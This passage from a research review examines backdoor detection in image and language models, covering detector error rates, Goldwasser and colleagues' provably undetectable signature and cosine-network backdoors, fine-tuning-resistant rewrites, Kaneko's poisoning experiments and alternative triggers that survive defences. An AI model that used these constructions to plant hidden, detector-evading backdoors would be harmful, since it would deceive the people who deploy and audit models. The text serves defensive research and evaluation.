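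The detection rate is also less certain than it would be with 35 unrelated test models. All 114 edited models are versions of three base models with two types of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination. The researchers split individual models at random between the training and test sets, so the training set contained closely related versions of nearly every edited test model. Holding out every version of one base model would have been a harder test and would have better measured performance on an unfamiliar base model.

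A false-positive rate near 10% could make most alarms false on a public site. If one model in a thousand carried such an edit and a defender scanned 10,000 models, the detector would flag about 9 of the 10 edited models along with 967 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Astra's audit would catch about 7 of the 10 with 97 false alarms if its rates held up, but it might need two hours for each model. Scanning first and auditing only the flagged models would take less time than auditing every model, but the audit would never see any edit that the scan missed.

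There is little reason to expect the five checks to work on backdoors made by training. *Lazare, veni foras* observes that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes to a few lists of weights. The checks look for one extreme neuron in one layer. If training spreads a backdoor across many layers in small adjustments, there may be no extreme neuron for the three checks based on the attack's design to find. The researchers tested the detector only on edits of the same family and say that other kinds of edit need testing. An attacker who knew the checks could also try to keep the edited weights within the normal range, though this might weaken the attack.

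Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the same neuron in the base model. They found that fine-tuning tended to reuse neurons' existing functions. This is another reason for doubt, because a trained backdoor may depend largely on neurons that also have ordinary functions. Some backdoors in image networks are similar, and survive fine-pruning because clean inputs activate the same neurons.

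Their comparison did help an auditor find hidden behaviours, however, and it doesn't depend on a neuron looking abnormal by itself. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also compares a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's, and uses the difference to find directions that reveal newly added behaviour. The defender needs no examples of the trigger, so this method suits trained backdoors better than the five checks do. But both methods need the base model, and they may miss a backdoor that was already in it.

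## Whether any measurable pattern could be universal

Every pattern described so far has held for some attacks and failed for others. Researchers may not have found a pattern that marks every backdoor yet, or no such pattern may exist, and theoretical results partly settle which is true.

### Why patterns recur

A backdoor has to turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output, which constrains the weights. Suppose a linear classifier chooses a class when its score reaches 10, and ordinary images spread this score evenly over 1,024 pixels, so each pixel contributes about 0.01. A 3×3 trigger patch that has to supply the full score needs about 1.1 from each of its nine pixels, over a hundred times as much.

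*AEVA* (2021) proves a version of this for linear models trained with squared error. Let $T$ be the set of pixels that the trigger covers, and let $\mu_i$ be how much an adversarial change, a small change computed to alter the output, alters pixel $i$. As the number of poisoned images grows,

$$\frac{\sum_{i\notin T}|\mu_i|}{\sum_{i}|\mu_i|}\to 0,$$

so almost all of the adversarial change falls on the trigger. For deep networks the same idea rests on experiments. It is also less distinctive there, because clean networks are sensitive to small computed changes too, and a faint trigger spread over the whole image doesn't need any pixel to have an extreme weight.

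The other half of the argument is that networks have spare capacity, so separate neurons are an easy way to store a backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) makes part of this precise by defining a model class's memorization capacity, roughly its room to learn a second rule without getting worse at the first. A poisoning attack is possible if and only if this capacity is above zero for triggered inputs. But this result concerns what the class of models can compute, so it doesn't show that the second rule will occupy its own neurons.

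Two properties of backdoored networks could explain why the patterns often generalise across attacks. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) summarises earlier work in which the gradients of the backdoor task and the ordinary task are orthogonal, so a training step on one barely affects the other. In that account, a thoroughly poisoned network also carries out its backdoor by a nearly affine map (multiplication by a fixed matrix, plus a constant). Both properties would make a backdoor easy to isolate. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that existing defences do particularly badly against attacks in which either property is weak, so these are tendencies of common attacks, and an attacker can avoid them.

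The claim that backdoors use few neurons therefore depends on measurements, mainly those of Xu and Koffas, who disabled ten published attacks by using the real trigger to choose which neurons to prune. Their own attack, Grond, is an exception, as are the backdoors in *Fine-Pruning* that share neurons with the network's normal behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors leave no pattern that a defender could find in a reasonable time. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns a model in which a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, reverses the decision.

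They call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test $A$ gives practically the same results on an honestly trained model $h$ and a backdoored one $\tilde h$:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

Here $n$ is the size of the problem, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. An efficient test that flags 90% of the backdoored models would therefore flag almost exactly 90% of the clean ones.

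The paper has two main results, which cover different models and different observers.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| What the observer may use | Answers to queries | The full model, the training data and the random numbers used in training |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a signature check to the model | Only the random numbers |
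| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (cosine networks), or the planted clique problem is (ReLU networks) |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. In the first construction, the model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if it is. An observer would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This is true even if the observer has the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check, and someone inspecting the weights might well notice it.

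The second construction hides the backdoor from an observer who can see everything. For cosine networks, the model is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random. A cosine changes sign when its input shifts by half a cycle:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)\big)=-\cos(2\pi u).$$

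The attacker picks a secret key $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to any input then reverses the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the answer.

In this network, the fractional parts of $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ all cluster around one half, whereas in a clean network they would be spread out. Anyone who has the secret direction $k$ could confirm this with one multiplication per neuron, but finding the pattern without $k$ is as hard as solving lattice problems on which much of post-quantum cryptography depends. Along $k$, the weights lie in thin, closely spaced layers, but their overall variance is almost the same as in a clean network, so spectral methods, which look for a direction of unusual variance, find nothing. There is also no small set of backdoor neurons to prune, because the trigger reverses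 every neuron.

The theorem rules out a single efficient test that catches every backdoor and passes clean models. Combining the known criteria wouldn't help, since a combination of efficient tests is itself an efficient test. The theorem does not rule out slower tests, or a test that works on most of the backdoors attackers actually use. The random-feature result also covers a kind of network that few people deploy, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training later changed the random weights. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to modern image classifiers in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, but they conjecture rather than prove that their backdoors are undetectable.

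A defender might also remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs. It works only if the noise is larger than the trigger, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate. Fine-tuning is less promising, because the same researchers prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. A defender would presumably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, though.

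### What the theorems leave open for poisoning

Neither construction poisons the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning probably can't be undetectable, because spectral defences catch it. That was a reasonable guess in 2022, but Adap-Blend and other attacks have since evaded those defences in several tests.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a firmer argument about a narrower question. If the attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels, as in ordinary dirty-label poisoning, the network has to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples, drawn in the same way, could then run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the network this way, even if it contains a secret key.

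Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply all 16 numbers by secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the easy rule on 86–94% of new inputs, and the defenders' models identified triggers with 85–93% accuracy. On the hard rule, neither did better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned the rule. The defenders' models also did about as well as the attackers' models on three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers.

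However, a defender rarely has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko partly addresses this by using an existing trigger-inversion method to generate candidate inputs and the backdoored model to label them. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. The method worked well for up to eight strings, though it usually needed more samples with three or more. Most runs failed with ten strings. The inversion method also had access to the text that the backdoor produced.

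Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not recognising that a network has a backdoor, so it doesn't imply that all poisoned networks share a pattern. For ordinary poisoning, nobody has proved or disproved that a universal test exists.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defenders who search the training data cannot distinguish a planted trigger from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about what clean data look like. If every photograph of a cow also shows grass, a defender cannot tell from the data whether the grass is an attacker's trigger or a coincidence. Every such defence therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and they prove guarantees for a detector based on that assumption. A faint trigger in a dataset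 with strong natural shortcuts would violate it.

### Patterns without an attack

Clean networks learn shortcuts too, and a detector may mistake these "natural trojans" for planted ones. To see how common the problem was in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. These models made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and at most 3% in the other three.

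The misjudged models tended to have more adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its input. In one round, half of them were trained on the same dataset, out of 11 datasets used. These tendencies did not hold in every round, and they don't show that the models had real weaknesses. The detectors may have generalised poorly to unusual models.

The test staff looked for real weaknesses in the September 2022 round, where the models classified traffic signs. For each model, they computed patches that would make it misclassify signs as consistently as possible. They used three patch sizes and placed the patches either on the sign or in the background. Large background patches worked on nearly every model, clean or poisoned. Success rates were generally similar for the two groups, though slightly lower on average for the poisoned models.

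The difference appeared in small patches on the sign, the form that the planted patch triggers took. Only poisoned models had small patches with success rates above 80%, and many of these were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. When the search started from a class with a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger. No small patch exceeded 80% if it shared neither a source nor a target class with a planted trigger, whereas the planted triggers themselves worked almost 100% of the time.

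Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans did not distort the programme's scores. That seems right for this round, but the gap between planted and natural trojans exists partly because TrojAI's staff designed the triggers to be almost perfectly reliable. A real attacker might accept a success rate of 70%, which would make the planted trigger much harder for a detector to distinguish from a natural weakness.

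A second experiment looked for shortcuts in a classifier of satellite photographs. Its error rate on military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00. The researchers had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which exaggerates the effect. They did not test whether shortcuts like this one fool backdoor detectors.

### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

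The rediscovered patches suggest that triggers other than the original may also activate a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had already argued this in 2020 in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They computed adversarial images for a smoothed version of a poisoned classifier, and a person then picked out colours or cropped pieces from the images. These worked as triggers, although the method used neither the original trigger nor the training data.

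Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched for such alternatives automatically. They first measured the average direction $d$ in which the planted trigger moves a network's late-layer features. When they moved the features of 100 clean images along this direction in a BadNets network, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then altered each image, within a limit on how much any pixel could change, to maximise

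$$J(x)=-\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y_t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle.$$

The first term rewards the network for choosing the target class $y_t$. The second, with weight $\beta$, rewards features $\varphi(x)$ that lie further along $d$.

They repeated the search after applying either the fine-tuning method from *BAN* or NAD, which trains the network to imitate a clean network's attention maps. These are the success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

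| Attack | No defence: planted | No defence: alternative | After BAN: planted | After BAN: alternative | After NAD: planted | After NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30 | 99.78 | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended | 83.98 | 99.53 | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 60.29 | 100.00 | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 88.32 | 92.36 | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

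Both defences reduced the planted trigger's success rate to near the 10% expected by chance, except when BAN was used against the input-aware attack. The alternative triggers still worked most of the time, and Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences left the backdoor in place.

The evidence for that is weaker than the table suggests, because Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on clean networks, and ordinary adversarial changes can also push images into a chosen class. Before any defence, a search without the second term did at least as well on all four attacks, with the same limit on pixel changes. The fact that the changes follow $d$ doesn't settle the matter either, since any change that makes the network choose the target class must move its last-layer features in a direction that favours that class. Abad and colleagues also call their theoretical argument a proof,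 but it assumes much of what it needs, including that the trigger moves most images in similar directions. They computed a new change for every image, whereas the patterns Sun and colleagues extracted are closer to an attacker's trigger.

Their results also suggest that a backdoor does not always make its target class easy to reach. When they altered images to cause any error at all, the networks rarely predicted the target class, which accounted for only 1.03% of predictions for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang had disturbed the weights instead, and most of the resulting errors went to the target class. Whether a network shows a pattern can therefore depend on how the defender probes it.

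If alternative triggers do use the same backdoor, a low success rate for the planted trigger doesn't show that a defence has removed the backdoor. TAC has a similar limitation because it records which channels respond to one trigger. Two triggers for the same class may activate different channels in the early layers, so pruning the channels that respond to one could leave the other working. Alternative triggers help with detection because a defender who finds any one of them doesn't need to recover the original. The defender still has to show that a clean network wouldn't respond to it in the same way.
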